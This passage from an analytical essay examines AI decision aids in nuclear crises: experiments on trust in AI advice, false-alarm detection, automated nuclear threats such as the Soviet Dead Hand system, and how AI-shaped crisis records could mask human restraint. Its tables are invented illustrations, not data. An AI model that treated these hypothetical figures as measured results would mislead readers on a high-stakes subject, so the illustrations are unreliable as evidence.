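The cadets' results are encouraging but are weak evidence about how presidents would behave. Cadets could check the shape of a wing in a picture, but no one can tell from a picture whether an air strike will start a war. They also worked alone, for bonus points worth 0.1% of a course. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so experience with newer AI tools may explain part of the difference between the groups, although a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background. The experiment also did not test whether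 people fail to act when a machine gives no warning.

Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, studied groups in a simulated nuclear crisis. The participants included strategic analysts, former military advisers and behavioural scientists. Each group played the same crisis three times, first without disruptive technology, then with AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and finally with added warnings about where bias might affect their decisions.

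In their reflections, participants said they trusted AI when it supported their views and dismissed it when it did not. They said it sometimes made them too confident and sometimes exposed hidden assumptions. These reflections are reported without counts, and the rounds had a fixed order, so practice could explain some differences between rounds.

If presidents trust AI in the same selective way, an aid's advice to hold back will not stop a leader who already wants to attack, and advice to attack could remove that leader's last doubts. A cautious leader would likewise dismiss aggressive advice, so keeping a person in charge would preserve restraint mainly when that person was already cautious.

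### The case for using AI in a crisis

People are not reliably restrained either. Savitsky apparently called for a nuclear torpedo on submarine B-59, and a real defense secretary ordered a general nuclear attack in the Proud Prophet war game. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output. If so, accepting the output would have saved everyone on board.

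AI might also correct some human biases. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop identified seven that matter in nuclear crises. For example, leaders may see their own military moves as defensive and similar moves by an opponent as aggressive. An aid could show a president how an American alert might look from Moscow, or list peaceful explanations for a Russian one.

The most practical benefit of AI may be fewer false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The software estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. AI could also compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Better fault detection might have shortened the American false alarms of June 1980, which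 came from a faulty chip.

Past data are also much better suited to this task than to forecasting war. The duty officer's decision did not affect whether a missile was in the air, so investigators can usually establish whether a past alarm was false. Developers can also use data from real missile launches. But they have no data from a large nuclear attack, so they could not be sure that software good at dismissing false alarms would recognise a real attack.

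Faster checks could leave more time for restraint. If officers need 10 of the 15 minutes available to verify a warning, the president has 5 left to decide. If AI cuts verification to 2 minutes, the president has 13. But the extra time helps only if the president gets to use it, and a government might instead plan to launch sooner.

Agahi also warns that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a threat, which requires political and military context. Agahi cites the 28 February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

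Singer doubts that leaders will ever let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. There is no record of a nuclear war to train a system on, and opponents could try to manipulate its inputs. Politicians are confident in their own judgement, and a democratic leader who proposed giving up that decision would face a public outcry. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. Singer also doubts that leaders would blindly follow AI advice that contradicted their own judgement.

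The workshop's finding about selective trust supports that last point. But a president can reject AI advice and still rely on a summary or a list of options that AI helped write. Singer himself thinks AI is making people more likely to start a nuclear war, because it fuels arms races, causes miscalculation and speeds up weapons.

### Nuclear threats without human discretion

A government may also have a reason to give up human control. An opponent can reasonably expect a leader to back down from a nuclear threat if carrying it out would bring nuclear retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could make such threats more believable by taking the choice away from the leader.

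In a survey experiment, British members of parliament and members of the public considered a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries, including Britain, if they came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated the threat.

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not contact the leadership, it would pass launch authority to a lower-level official, who would still have to decide whether to launch. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could use a more fully automated system to protect a conquest.

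An invented example shows why a more effective threat can also be more dangerous.

| | Leader decides | Automated threat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the opponent defies the threat | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of a nuclear attack if the opponent defies it | 2% | 60% |
| Overall chance of a nuclear attack | 1.6% | 6% |

The automated threat succeeds 90% of the time instead of 20%, but a nuclear attack is almost four times as likely. A false alarm that triggered the system would add to the risk.

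Answers to a survey are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do. The threatening government would also have to prove to its opponent that nobody could switch the system off at the last moment, which would be difficult. Still, the experiment shows a gap in Singer's argument. A confident leader who would never let AI make a decision for him might automate a threat because he expects to win without carrying it out.

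### How later records could hide human restraint

If decision aids become common, the crisis record will increasingly describe people and machines together. Suppose leaders use an aid in 50 future severe crises and hold back in 45 of them. The aid could have weakened or strengthened their restraint.

| | Aid weakened restraint | Aid strengthened restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Crises in which leaders would have held back without the aid | 48 | 30 |
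| Crises in which the aid persuaded them to use force | 3 | 0 |
| Crises in which the aid persuaded them to hold back | 0 | 15 |
| Crises in which they held back | 45 | 45 |

A researcher could not tell from a dataset of actions whether the aid was dangerous or had prevented 15 attacks, because the totals would be the same in both cases. Comparing the new record with crises before the aid was introduced might help, but the opponents, weapons and leaders would also have changed.

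Errors could then pass from one aid to the next. In the earlier invented record, leaders used force in 4% of severe crises, but a model trained on their decisions without data on severity would recommend it in 31%. If later leaders followed that model in half of severe crises and their own judgement in the rest, they would use force in about 17.5% of these crises. A new model trained on those decisions would learn the first model's error as if it were human judgement. Even if the new training data included severity, the model would recommend force in severe crises more than four times as often as the original leaders used it.

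The extra attacks would reveal more about the consequences of force, but they could do terrible harm. If the aid instead made leaders more cautious, there would be even fewer attacks to learn from, making it harder to find out whether the extra caution was necessary.

Governments could keep human judgement measurable by asking leaders to record a provisional decision before they see an aid's recommendation. Kahn and colleagues could measure the effect of advice because participants answered before they received it. In a real crisis this step would take time, and leaders who knew advice was coming might give less thought to their first answer. Comparing the two decisions would also miss any influence from software that had already selected the reports leaders read.

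Military exercises could fill some of that gap. Organisers could randomly assign teams to work with or without an aid from the start, including when they gather intelligence. Researchers should also separate crises in which leaders used AI from older ones. The current ICB dataset ends before language models became part of Maven, so its cases remain a useful baseline for how leaders decided without language models.
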